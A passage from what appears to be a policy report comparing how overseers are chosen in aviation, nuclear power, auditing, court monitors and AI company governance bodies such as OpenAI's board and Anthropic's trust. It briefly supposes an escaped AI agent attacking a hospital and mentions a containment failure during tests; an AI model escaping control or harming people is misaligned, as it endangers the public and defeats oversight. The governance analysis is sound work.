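The rules on refusals and withdrawn applications would be easy to copy in AI because they require no new appointing body, only a duty to disclose every review a company starts. They would address the worst case in the earlier example of five evaluators, in which a company commissions several private reviews and publishes a clean one.

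The stricter vetting caused a shortage of certifiers, as many left the market or took a long time to requalify. Manufacturers waited months or years for certificates, and the EU had to postpone its deadlines so that hospitals wouldn't lose devices they needed. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the rules. A government that suddenly tightened its requirements for AI evaluators could cause a similar shortage, and there are far fewer AI evaluators than device certifiers.

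### The arrangements side by side

The row for AI describes the usual arrangement in late 2026.

| Field | Who selects the overseer | Who pays | Who can remove it | What it can stop | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft certification (US) | The manufacturer, with FAA approval of each new member since 2022 | The manufacturer | The manufacturer or the FAA | Approval of a design or a finished plane | Long fall in deaths, then two 737 MAX crashes |
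| Resident nuclear inspectors (US) | The NRC | Mostly the operators, through compulsory fees | The NRC | Operation of a plant, through an NRC order | No accident as serious as Three Mile Island since 1979, but a near miss at Davis-Besse |
| Nuclear peer review (US) | INPO, which the utilities founded | The utilities | The utilities acting together | Nothing directly; works through peers and insurance premiums | Weak at Peach Bottom until the NRC stepped in |
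| Research review boards (US) | The institution, or the sponsor that hires a commercial board | The institution or the sponsor | The institution or sponsor; the government can also act against a board | A study on human subjects | One of three commercial boards approved a fake study; overall effectiveness unknown |
| Medical device certifiers (EU) | The manufacturer, from a government-approved list | The manufacturer | The manufacturer can switch; the national authority can withdraw approval | Sale of a higher-risk device | Missed the PIP fraud; stricter rules since 2021 |
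| Frontier AI evaluators | The developer | Often the developer | The developer | Nothing directly | Too short to judge |

These cases help show which combinations of powers a government can run in practice and where each tends to fail, but none isolates the effect of who appoints the overseers. Nuclear inspectors differ from device certifiers in their powers, their funding, the machines they inspect and who appoints them, so the better record in nuclear power could have several causes. Gujarat's pollution audits remain better evidence about cause and effect.

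### What these fields had that AI lacks

An engineer in Boeing's unit checks a design against written federal requirements, but AI evaluators have much less to check against. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisations differ substantially over what counts as a dangerous capability or an acceptable risk, and that evaluators often don't state their criteria for a pass or fail. Bommasani and colleagues likewise concluded that AI lacks a rigorous science of evaluation.

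This makes outside appointment harder to do well. A civil servant can check whether a candidate for Boeing's unit knows the aviation rules, but has no equivalent test for someone who will judge whether a developer can control its agents. The choice of evaluator also matters more, because a lenient reviewer and a strict one will probably disagree often unless a rule settles the answer.

The older fields set up overseers before their standards were complete. Congress required research review boards in 1974, five years before the commission it created to set out the ethical principles behind them published its report. INPO wrote many of its criteria after it started inspecting nuclear plants. AI evaluators could develop standards in the same way, but the people who do the early work will have a lot of influence over the standards, which is a reason not to let developers alone choose the evaluators.

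Failures are also easier to count in aviation than in AI. Crashes are public and investigators establish their causes, so people can tell from the numbers whether the whole system is improving. AI has had incidents but no catastrophe, and companies report many of the incidents themselves. Neither a government nor the companies could therefore prove from the record that their own choice of evaluators was better, and it is the companies that are asking the public to rely on theirs.

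Medical research had the same difficulty, and the GAO's test with a fake gel suggests a way round it. A government body could test evaluators with planted flaws, without warning, instead of relying on them to publish how often they catch such flaws. This would need a developer's cooperation or a model built for the purpose, but it would produce evidence about evaluators years before real disasters could. An appointing body could use the results to decide which evaluators to assign.

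The pace of change in AI is a more serious objection to copying these systems. An airliner stays in production for decades, while Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes its system. They also say that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks to examine a model, compared with months in aviation and nuclear power. If the government took 30 days to approve each team member, as the FAA can, the approval could take longer than the review. A standing list of approved people would avoid most of the delay. Frequent changes also favour inspectors who stay on site over certifiers who visit once, but on-site inspectors have more to fear from the company's power to end the arrangement.

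Aviation is less stable than it looks, because manufacturers modify existing planes. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, treating the 737 MAX as a variant of an old plane encouraged Boeing's engineers to think of the MCAS flight-control software as a small addition, and they did not study closely enough how it would affect the rest of the aircraft. AI developers constantly update existing models. A company that can decide its own update is too minor for a fresh review has some of the same power as a company that chooses its reviewer.

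The biggest difference between AI and these fields is that AI developers don't need a licence. A plane can't be sold, a drug trial can't start, and an implant can't reach a European hospital until somebody has approved it. Without such a requirement, a government could name an excellent AI evaluator and the developer could refuse to let the evaluator in. For now, this is a strong practical argument for accepting evaluators the companies choose, since the alternative may be no access.

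But letting developers choose their own evaluators would be more dangerous if legislators required a favourable evaluation to license a model for release. Evaluators would then face the same pressure as rating agencies paid by bond issuers, and legislators would have recreated the system that certified PIP. The case for outside appointment therefore gets stronger as evaluations gain legal force.

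Brundage and colleagues draw a different lesson from aviation. They favour private auditors under public oversight, arguing that government agencies struggle to match private salaries and keep specialists. Many of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that could become those auditors, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the answer. The salary problem is real, and probably worse in AI than in aviation. But the NRC charges the companies it regulates for the cost of regulating them, and a government could charge AI developers enough to pay its evaluators well. It would not need many evaluators, because only a handful of companies develop frontier AI models, whereas the NRC keeps inspectors at more than 50 sites.

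## How company law appoints auditors, directors and monitors

Shareholders had trouble with company-chosen reviewers long before AI developers existed. They rely on accounts that the company's managers prepare, so they need an auditor to check those accounts. But thousands of scattered shareholders can't easily hire an auditor together, and in the United States before 2002 the managers usually did it for them. Managers could also reward an obliging auditor with other work. In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other services. Congress rewrote the rules in July 2002, after Enron collapsed.

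### The American system after Enron

The U.S. Congress, in the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, left the company as the auditor's client but changed who acts for the company and who checks the auditor:

1. The company's board of directors forms an audit committee from its own members. They can't take consulting or advisory fees from the company, or have any other affiliation with it.
2. The committee hires the audit firm, sets its pay, supervises its work, and settles its disagreements with managers about the accounts. The company must provide whatever money the committee decides the audit needs.
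3. The audit firm must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that the Act created. The PCAOB sets auditing standards, inspects firms' work and can punish them.
4. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the stock market, appoints the PCAOB's five members. It also approves the PCAOB's rules and budget, and can reduce or cancel its penalties.
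5. Listed companies pay for the PCAOB through a compulsory levy.

The company still chooses and pays its audit firm, but the managers who wrote the accounts don't make the choice, and a public body re-examines some of the auditor's work. An AI developer could copy the first safeguard by letting independent directors hire its evaluators, so that the executives who want to release a model don't pick the people who test it, but no existing body could re-examine the evaluators' work.

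The Act also blocks some less obvious ways a company could influence its auditor. An audit firm can't keep a client's books, value its assets or manage its staff, and can sell the client tax advice only if the audit committee agrees. The partner in charge must step down from the audit after five years. Managers may not coerce or mislead the auditor, and the committee must have a way for employees to report accounting problems anonymously. Under similar rules, an organisation that evaluates an AI developer's models could not also consult for the developer's researchers.

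Congress was equally careful about who could sit on the PCAOB. Exactly two of the five members must be accountants, which gives the board some expertise without giving the profession control. If an accountant chairs the board, they must not have practiced for at least five years beforehand. Members work full time and can't take money from audit firms, apart from fixed pensions. Fines pay for accounting scholarships, so the board makes no money by imposing them.

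Companies pay the levy in proportion to their market value. The SEC (2026) set the listed companies' part of the levy at $280.3 million for 2026, so a company with 1 per cent of the paying companies' total market value would pay about $2.8 million, regardless of which firm audits it or what the inspectors find.

The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. At each of the four biggest firms, inspectors review 50 to 60 audits a year and choose them by risk, according to the National Law Review's *What Directors Should be Asking About the Audit and the Auditors Now*. Auditors don't know in advance which of their files an inspector will open. The Act keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. That gives firms a good reason to fix the problems but leaves investors unaware of them.

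### Whether audits improved

The Act covered every listed company, so nobody could run an experiment like the one in Gujarat. Foreign audit firms allow a comparison instead, because some governments, including China's, refused for years to let PCAOB inspectors in. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), the accounting scholar Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors of US-listed foreign companies that the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it couldn't. Those open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The results suggest that inspection helps even when companies pay their own auditors, as all of these did. But countries that admit inspectors may differ from the others in ways that are hard to measure.

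Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011) that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies after the Act, and that these tended to be the worse firms. Their former clients then became more likely to receive a warning that they might fail. Inspection had apparently removed some of the lenient auditors that companies could have hired.

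The evidence on audit committees is more mixed. Joseph Carcello and Terry Neal (2003) studied American companies before the Act and found that a more independent committee better protected an auditor from dismissal after the auditor warned that the company might fail. This is encouraging for AI, where evaluators fear losing access if they write a harsh report. But when Jeffrey Cohen, Ganesh Krishnamoorthy and Arnold Wright interviewed 30 experienced auditors for *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era* (2010), many said that managers still drove decisions to hire and dismiss auditors, even though committees had become more active and knowledgeable. A chief financial officer who works with the auditor every week can easily steer directors who meet a few times a year. The directors aren't wholly independent either, since shareholders usually elect them from a list drawn up by the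 existing board, with one name for each seat.

Many audits are still poor. PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 46 per cent of the audits reviewed in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. Inspectors look for risky audits, so the average audit is probably better, and a badly supported opinion can still be correct. But these failure rates are high for a system that had been running for two decades.

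Audit firms have also cheated on inspections. KPMG hired staff from the PCAOB, and between 2015 and 2017 some of its partners used leaked lists of planned inspections to improve audit files before inspectors reviewed them. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019. A public body that tested AI evaluators with planted flaws would have to guard against similar leaks, particularly if its staff hoped to work for those evaluators later.

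There is better evidence for inspecting auditors than for having a committee of directors choose them. An AI developer that let its directors choose its evaluators would be adopting the less proven of these two measures.

### The audit board's own overseer

The Act allowed the SEC to remove a PCAOB member only for good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010, so the SEC can now replace members whenever it likes. *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift* (Ho, 2026) reports that SEC chairman Paul Atkins pushed out the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, in July 2025. In January 2026 he replaced most of the other members, including one whose term ran until October 2027, according to CFO Brew's *SEC chair taps four new PCAOB members* (2026).

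The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent 40 years at Ernst & Young, one of the four biggest audit firms, but he retired in 2019 and so satisfies the five-year rule. The law firm Gunderson Dettmer, in *‘A New Day at the PCAOB’* (2026), took the appointments as a sign that the board would become friendlier to industry. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* noted that new administrations have replaced the board before.

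The SEC also cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4 per cent, to $362.1 million, and the chair's pay by 52 per cent. The PCAOB has approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). It also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). The board delayed a new standard for audit firms' quality controls, and Logothetis then told staff to seek comments on some of the standard's provisions (Mondaq, 2026, *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting*).

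None of this proves that inspections have become weaker. Logothetis says he wants rigorous audits, and in November the board created five specialised enforcement units. But the levy protects the PCAOB only from the firms it inspects. The SEC controls the PCAOB's members and budget, and could make it more lenient without a change in the law. Congress could abolish it altogether. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to do so and move its work into the SEC, but the Senate dropped the provision.

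### Monitors imposed by prosecutors and courts

A company that breaks the law may have to accept a monitor, an outsider who checks for a few years whether it keeps its promises to reform. Prosecutors often make this a condition of dropping or postponing a charge. The company pays the monitor, usually a lawyer, but can't dismiss them for a critical report.

Under the US Justice Department's usual procedure for choosing a monitor, the company proposes three candidates and says which it prefers. Prosecutors interview them and recommend one, a committee reviews the recommendation, and a senior official makes the final decision. The company can keep out people it finds unacceptable, and the government can reject anyone who seems too close to the company. An AI developer could propose evaluators in the same way. A public body would then use the developer's knowledge of the field but still make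 the final choice.

The committee exists partly to keep prosecutors from favoring people they know. In 2007 Chris Christie, then the chief federal prosecutor in New Jersey, chose John Ashcroft's firm to monitor Zimmer, a maker of artificial hips and knees. Christie had served under Ashcroft when Ashcroft was attorney general, and the firm expected to earn between $28 million and $52 million. After an outcry, the Justice Department barred individual prosecutors from choosing monitors on their own.

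Sometimes a judge appoints the monitor. Princess Cruise Lines, a subsidiary of Carnival, pleaded guilty in 2016 to crimes that included dumping oily waste at sea. A court-appointed monitor then reported to the judge about Carnival's ships, but Carnival secretly sent teams to prepare ships before inspections. The judge had the power to punish this deception and summoned Carnival's top executives to court in 2019. The company admitted breaking the terms of its probation and paid another $20 million.

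### The dispute over Boeing's monitor

After two 737 MAX crashes, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government by deceiving the regulators who approved the plane's flight-control software. In 2021 they agreed to postpone the case without requiring an independent monitor. After a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. That summer Boeing agreed to plead guilty and accept a monitor for three years.

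Under Boeing's plea deal, the Justice Department would choose the monitor with "input" from Boeing, according to ABC News' *The judge handling Boeing's plea deal asks Justice Department to explain*. Boeing could strike out one of six candidates. The monitor would report to the department instead of the court, and Boeing's probation would not require it to follow the monitor's recommendations, according to the ruling quoted in Kowatek's *Judge rejects Boeing plea deal that was opposed by families*.

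Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December 2024. He objected to a clause that he said required the parties to consider race when choosing the monitor, and he thought the court should have a larger role. KTVZ quotes him as saying that the government's attempt to ensure compliance "has failed" and that the public interest "requires the court to step in".

Boeing's right to strike out a candidate was probably the least troubling part of the deal. Boeing could have removed the candidate it feared most, but it couldn't have chosen a friendly one, and the department would still have had five names to choose from. Letting Boeing ignore the monitor's advice without breaching its probation was a bigger concession.

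The dispute was over how much say Boeing should have in choosing its overseer. Instead of offering the judge a larger role, the department agreed in May 2025 to drop the charge if Boeing paid or invested a further $1.1 billion, and the new agreement let Boeing alone choose its compliance consultant, as Fortune (2025) reported.

O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, concluding that he had no authority to stop the agreement. He still wrote that it "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public", according to The Daily Record's *US appeals court upholds decision to dismiss Boeing criminal case* (2026). The victims' families had also argued that the agreement was unenforceable because the time limit for refiling the charge had passed, according to the dismissal order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas (2025). The Fifth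 Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, rejected their challenge in March.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI could also end in a settlement that requires a monitor. The Boeing case suggests that, besides securing a say in who gets the job, the state should make sure that the monitor reports to the court and that OpenAI has to act on the findings or explain to a judge why it won't.

### Investors can vote or sell

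Audit committees and the PCAOB exist mainly to protect investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's stated purpose is to protect investors by making corporate disclosures more accurate. Shareholders who distrust a company's audit committee can vote against its members, and they can usually sell their shares if they lose the vote. An escaped AI agent might attack a hospital whose patients have no vote at the company that built the agent and no shares to sell. Brundage and colleagues observe that outsiders bear AI's risks but have little ability to scrutinise or contest them.

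The interests of investors and the public can also conflict. An AI company worth $1 trillion might consider a release that has a 99 per cent chance of adding $50 billion to its value and a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that destroys the company and costs other people $20 trillion. On average, shareholders would gain about $40 billion, because they can't lose more than the company is worth, while everyone else would lose $200 billion. Directors who represented the shareholders perfectly could approve the release even after an honest evaluator had told them all of this.

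Large investment funds narrow the gap, because they own shares in thousands of companies and a disaster would damage many of them. But they would count only the harm to their own portfolios, and much of what people could lose, including their lives, isn't in anyone's portfolio.

The Boeing families were in the same position as people exposed to AI risk. Judge O'Connor sympathized with them, but they still didn't get a monitor. A crime victims' rights law allowed them to argue against the deal, but the appeals court held that it gave them no "unlimited right" to appeal the dismissal. Their lawyer also argued that the Justice Department had not properly consulted them, as he recounted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Boeing's shareholders, by contrast, could replace its directors.

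### Directors' duties, benefit corporations and seats for others

Company law can protect people other than shareholders. Directors already have a duty to oversee serious risks to the company, which may include risks to the public. In 2021 a Delaware court allowed shareholders to sue Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX because the board allegedly had no committee or regular process for overseeing aircraft safety. A similar ruling against an AI developer would give its directors a strong reason to monitor dangerous models. But Boeing's directors owed this duty to the company, so when the case settled for $237.5 million, their insurers paid the money to Boeing and the crash victims' families received none of it.

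A public benefit corporation may make profits but must also pursue a public benefit written into its charter. Anthropic and OpenAI's main business are both registered as public benefit corporations in Delaware. Directors of such companies there must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated benefit. If they turned down the release in the example above, they could say that they were following their legal duty. Directors of an ordinary company would have to explain how the refusal served the shareholders in the end.

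Delaware law lets only shareholders, not the people affected, sue to enforce that balance. In a private company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares, which would be a $10 billion stake in a company worth $500 billion. Courts will also accept almost any informed decision by directors who have no personal conflict of interest. The company must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter requires it.

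A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation, which in Delaware generally takes only a majority vote of the shares. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had dropped its benefit status in Nevada in 2024 without announcing it. Benefit status does little to restrain directors unless they already want to be careful, in which case it is useful to them.

Seats on the board would give other groups votes. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers' representatives must hold half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. Shareholders can usually still outvote the workers' side because they can choose the chair, who may break a tie. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining found in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021) that a weaker German rule, which reserved a third of the seats for workers, increased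 investment but did not raise wages.

At Volkswagen, workers held half the seats on the supervisory board and the state of Lower Saxony held two more, yet the company fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. The people who breathed the exhaust had no seat, and both the workers and the state had an interest in selling more cars.

Staff seats on an AI developer's board would have some of the same problems. Employees often know about dangers before outsiders do, and a director they elected could raise their concerns without going through managers. But many employees own shares, and a delayed release could cost them a lot of money. A seat for the wider public would avoid that conflict, but if the existing directors filled it, they would again be choosing the person meant to check them.

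## Judging the boards and trusts that AI companies have set up

A company that fills a public seat on its own board is choosing its own critic, but some critics are much harder to ignore or dismiss than others. Technology companies have set up several bodies to check themselves, and the same questions help in judging each one: who chose the first members, who chooses their successors, what the members can block, who can override or abolish them, and what happened when they disagreed with management. The table answers all but the last question, which is usually the most informative.

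| Body | Who chose the first members | Who chooses successors | What it can block | Who can override or end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI council (2019) | Google | Never arose | Nothing | Google |
| Axon's AI ethics board (2018–2022) | Axon | Axon | Nothing | Axon |
| Meta's Oversight Board (since 2020) | Meta, then Meta and the co-chairs | The board, with its trustees' approval | Meta's decisions on individual posts | Meta can't close it alone, but can stop giving it new money |
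| OpenAI's nonprofit board (since 2015) | OpenAI's founders | The board | Any release, through its safety committee | Nobody by vote; state attorneys general can go to court |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (since 2023) | Anthropic's board | The trustees, after consulting Anthropic | Nothing directly; it elects most directors | Very large majorities of stockholders |

### Advisory boards at Google and Axon

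In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on problems such as facial recognition. One of them was Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against her because of her views on transgender people and immigration, and another member declined his seat. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it. The council never met, so we can't tell whether its advice would have changed anything. But Google could close it at will, and did so for reasons unrelated to the quality of its advice.

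The ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, lasted longer and had some influence. In 2019 it advised the company not to put face recognition on its cameras, and Axon agreed. In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a limited trial of police drones armed with Tasers. A gunman then killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon's chief executive announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project within days of announcing it.

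The resignations probably did more than the vote, because they publicly embarrassed the company. But members can only resign once, and Axon lost most of its experienced critics when they left. If an AI developer ignored its advisers, they would face the same choice between staying on and resigning in protest, which would end their access to the company.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, tried to create an overseer it couldn't easily close. In 2019 it put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for an Oversight Board that would hear appeals about posts, and in 2022 it promised another $150 million. Changing the board's charter requires the agreement of Meta, the trustees and the board. But the money will eventually run out, and nobody can make Meta provide more. The board laid off some of its staff in 2024.

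Meta picked the four original co-chairs of its Oversight Board, then worked with them to choose the other 16 of the first 20 members. Since then, the board has selected its own new members, and the trustees have formally appointed them for three-year terms. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for how the member decided a case. Meta therefore has much less influence over the board's membership now than it did at the start.

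The board's rulings bind Meta only on whether a particular post stays up, and Meta must carry them out unless doing so would break the law. Anything broader is a recommendation, which Meta must answer publicly within 60 days but can reject. In 2023, for example, the board ruled that Meta should have removed a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and it recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend his accounts.

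By the board's own count, Meta had fully or partly carried out, or was working on, about three-quarters of the board's more than 300 recommendations by the end of 2025. That is a respectable record for advice that Meta could have ignored. Some of it made a practical difference, such as getting Meta to tell people which rule their post had broken. But easy and hard changes count equally in that total, and a company that accepts advice on notices may still resist advice that would lose it users or political favour.

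The board has also had trouble finding out what Meta does. Meta told the board that a programme called cross-check applied to only a small number of decisions. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* revealed, from a leak, that the programme had shielded millions of prominent users from ordinary enforcement. The board, which learned only through the leak how misleading Meta's answer was, complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming.

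The most serious test came in January 2025, when Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board had spent four years interpreting those rules, but Meta decides what its policies are, and the board had no power to delay the change. In April it criticised Meta for acting hastily and for not saying publicly whether it had studied the effects on human rights. The board still hears complaints about how Meta applies its policies, and in January 2026 it took its first case about Meta's power to ban an account permanently.

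AI developers could use a similar body for disputes with individual users. For example, if OpenAI refused a security researcher access to its cyber model, the researcher could appeal to a panel whose rulings OpenAI had promised to follow. This would do less for people at risk from a release. They have no particular decision to appeal until something has gone wrong, so they need a body that can stop the company itself.

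### The week OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a mission to make sure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a company that could raise money from investors, but it left the nonprofit's board in charge. Few overseers of a technology company have had as much legal power as these directors, who chose their own successors and had a duty to pursue the mission even when that cost investors money.

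On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no details. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many were loyal to Altman, but they also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares valued the company at about $86 billion. Five days after his dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

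A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the episode concluded that the directors had the authority to dismiss Altman. But they could not run an AI company without staff or computing power. By contrast, a nuclear regulator's order to close a plant stands even if every employee threatens to quit. The directors also weakened their position by refusing to explain the dismissal, since employees who heard only Altman's side had little reason to support the board.

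An internal board might still be able to hold back a dangerous model. The dispute at OpenAI was about whether the directors could trust Altman, and the law firm found that concerns about product safety had not caused it. If a board had published evidence that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, many of the same employees might have supported the board. But a board that expects a revolt may be afraid to act on weaker evidence.

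The episode also casts doubt on how much directors know. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI's new chairman answered that the law firm's review had not found a safety problem behind the dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary of that review, so outsiders have little evidence for judging whom to believe.

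### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of its business. State attorneys general supervise charities, and the two with authority over OpenAI were Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where it is registered, and Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters. After talks with both, and objections from former employees and other critics, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

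The restructuring took effect that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the business, which became a public benefit corporation. In return for the attorneys general not opposing the plan, OpenAI accepted several conditions:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
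- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair can't be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, would not sit on the company's board.
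- OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to how it governs itself.

When OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, its members included Altman, the chief executive, who was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions. He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Under the 2025 terms, the committee can stop a release without persuading Altman, which hired evaluators cannot do. It can also question the company's safety practices while a model is still in development.

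OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general are harder to abandon than promises in a blog post, because Jennings or Bonta could argue in court that directors who put profit before safety had broken the terms on which the restructuring went ahead. But the foundation's board, rather than either attorney general, picks the committee's members, and when the restructuring took effect nearly everyone on that board was also a director of the company. A director who had just approved a commercial plan on one board could hardly review it impartially on the other. The requirement for two separate directors reduced this overlap but did not end it.

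The committee should have had plenty to do in 2026. Because its remit includes development, it could have demanded better containment before the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in in July. It was also designed to make decisions like OpenAI's in September to delay its newest model. But news reports described the delay as the company's choice, which leaves open whether the committee ordered it, approved it or heard about it afterwards. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the committee's decisions. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether the committee is working hard in private or approving everything.

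### Anthropic's trust and its special share

According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company wanted its directors to be more accountable than benefit-corporation status alone would make them, so it gave a special Class T share to trustees with no financial stake in the company. The share pays no dividends and carries no vote on most matters, but it lets the trustees elect and remove certain directors.

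According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by people who helped design the trust, the trustees would elect a gradually increasing number of directors. They appointed their first, Jay Kreps, the head of a data software company, in May 2024. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, states that the directors the trust elects will make up a majority of the board.

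Anthropic's board chose the original five trustees. The existing trustees now select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic" (Anthropic, 2026). Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, joined in January, followed by Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, in July and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, in October. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organisation and is the only one of the original five still serving. The other trustee, Richard Fontaine, runs a national security think tank. One seat was still empty in late October, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

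These are accomplished people, but none of them became known for work on AI safety. The original trustees included Paul Christiano, who helped develop a method that most AI companies now use to train models on human judgements. He left in 2024 for a government post. Stubbs comes closest. He has written about why AI models can make scientific results hard to reproduce, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*. Trustees can get technical advice, and a former central banker may be better than a computer scientist at standing up to a powerful chief executive. But the company describes the trust as having expertise in AI safety, and filling the empty seat is an obvious chance to add some.

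Trustees hold no shares, but they can have other ties to the company. Cuéllar was on the trust in July. By the end of September he was no longer a trustee and had become "Anthropic's global face", as *Who is Tino Cuéllar, the ex-justice Anthropic trusts* (Pho, 2026) puts it. Nothing suggests that he was soft on Anthropic as a trustee, but trustees who might want a job at the company have a reason not to annoy its managers. US audit rules make an accountant wait before chairing the body that inspects audit firms, and similar caution would make sense when an overseer moves to the company. Stubbs's tie is weaker, closer to a customer's than a colleague's. *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (The Harvard Crimson, 2026) reports that he had helped Harvard get access to several companies' AI models, including Claude.

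The trustees' power over any particular safety decision is indirect. Suppose they thought the next version of Claude was too dangerous to release and Amodei wanted to release it anyway. They could advise him against it, but according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the company's filing denies them any authority over strategy or daily management. They could not dismiss him either, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them with others who would overrule him. The threat of replacement would be powerful in a long dispute, but the model could be released before the trustees had found and vetted new directors.

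No such dispute has become public. In 2026 the trustees publicly used their powers to appoint people, including Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, who joined the board in April. Anthropic temporarily withdrew its Mythos and Fable models in June, but NDTV Profit's *Former Fed Chairman Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust* attributes this to a dispute with the Trump administration over cybersecurity and does not mention any involvement by the trust. The trustees may have influenced decisions in private, since Anthropic expects them to advise its leaders on major risks, but the public has no way to check.

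### How a stock-market listing would change the trust's position

Stockholders have always had a way to override Anthropic's trust. Under the 2023 design, a large enough majority can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rises as the trust gains power. The trust's designers called the arrangement a "modest experiment", according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, and it is sensible to keep a way out of an experiment. But when Anthropic announced the trust, it did not publish the percentages, so outsiders couldn't tell whether two big investors could make changes or whether nearly all stockholders would have to agree.

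Anthropic's planned listing would change how shareholder votes are divided. Its seven co-founders would jointly hold one Class F share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, however many other shares the company issues. Each founder would have one vote on how to use it, so any four could control it, as *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) notes. If the founders couldn't reach a majority, the share's votes would follow those of the public shareholders. The share would disappear once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

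The trust would keep its majority on the board, and its own share has no expiry date. The founders would elect the other directors. Public shareholders would normally have no say in either group, so those who disliked how Anthropic handled risk could only sell their shares. In a draft quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Anthropic justifies this by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The arrangement protects the company from investors who would rather release a model early, but it does nothing to protect the public if the founders misjudge a risk.

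Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if employees agree. Non-founder employees would get a special Class E share that votes on certain protected matters, and their voting power would depend almost entirely on how much of their stock they had pledged to charity. On this reading, neither managers nor investors could defeat the trust alone, which is a real safeguard. But managers and staff united against OpenAI's board in 2023, and a similar alliance at Anthropic could defeat the trustees without breaking the rules.

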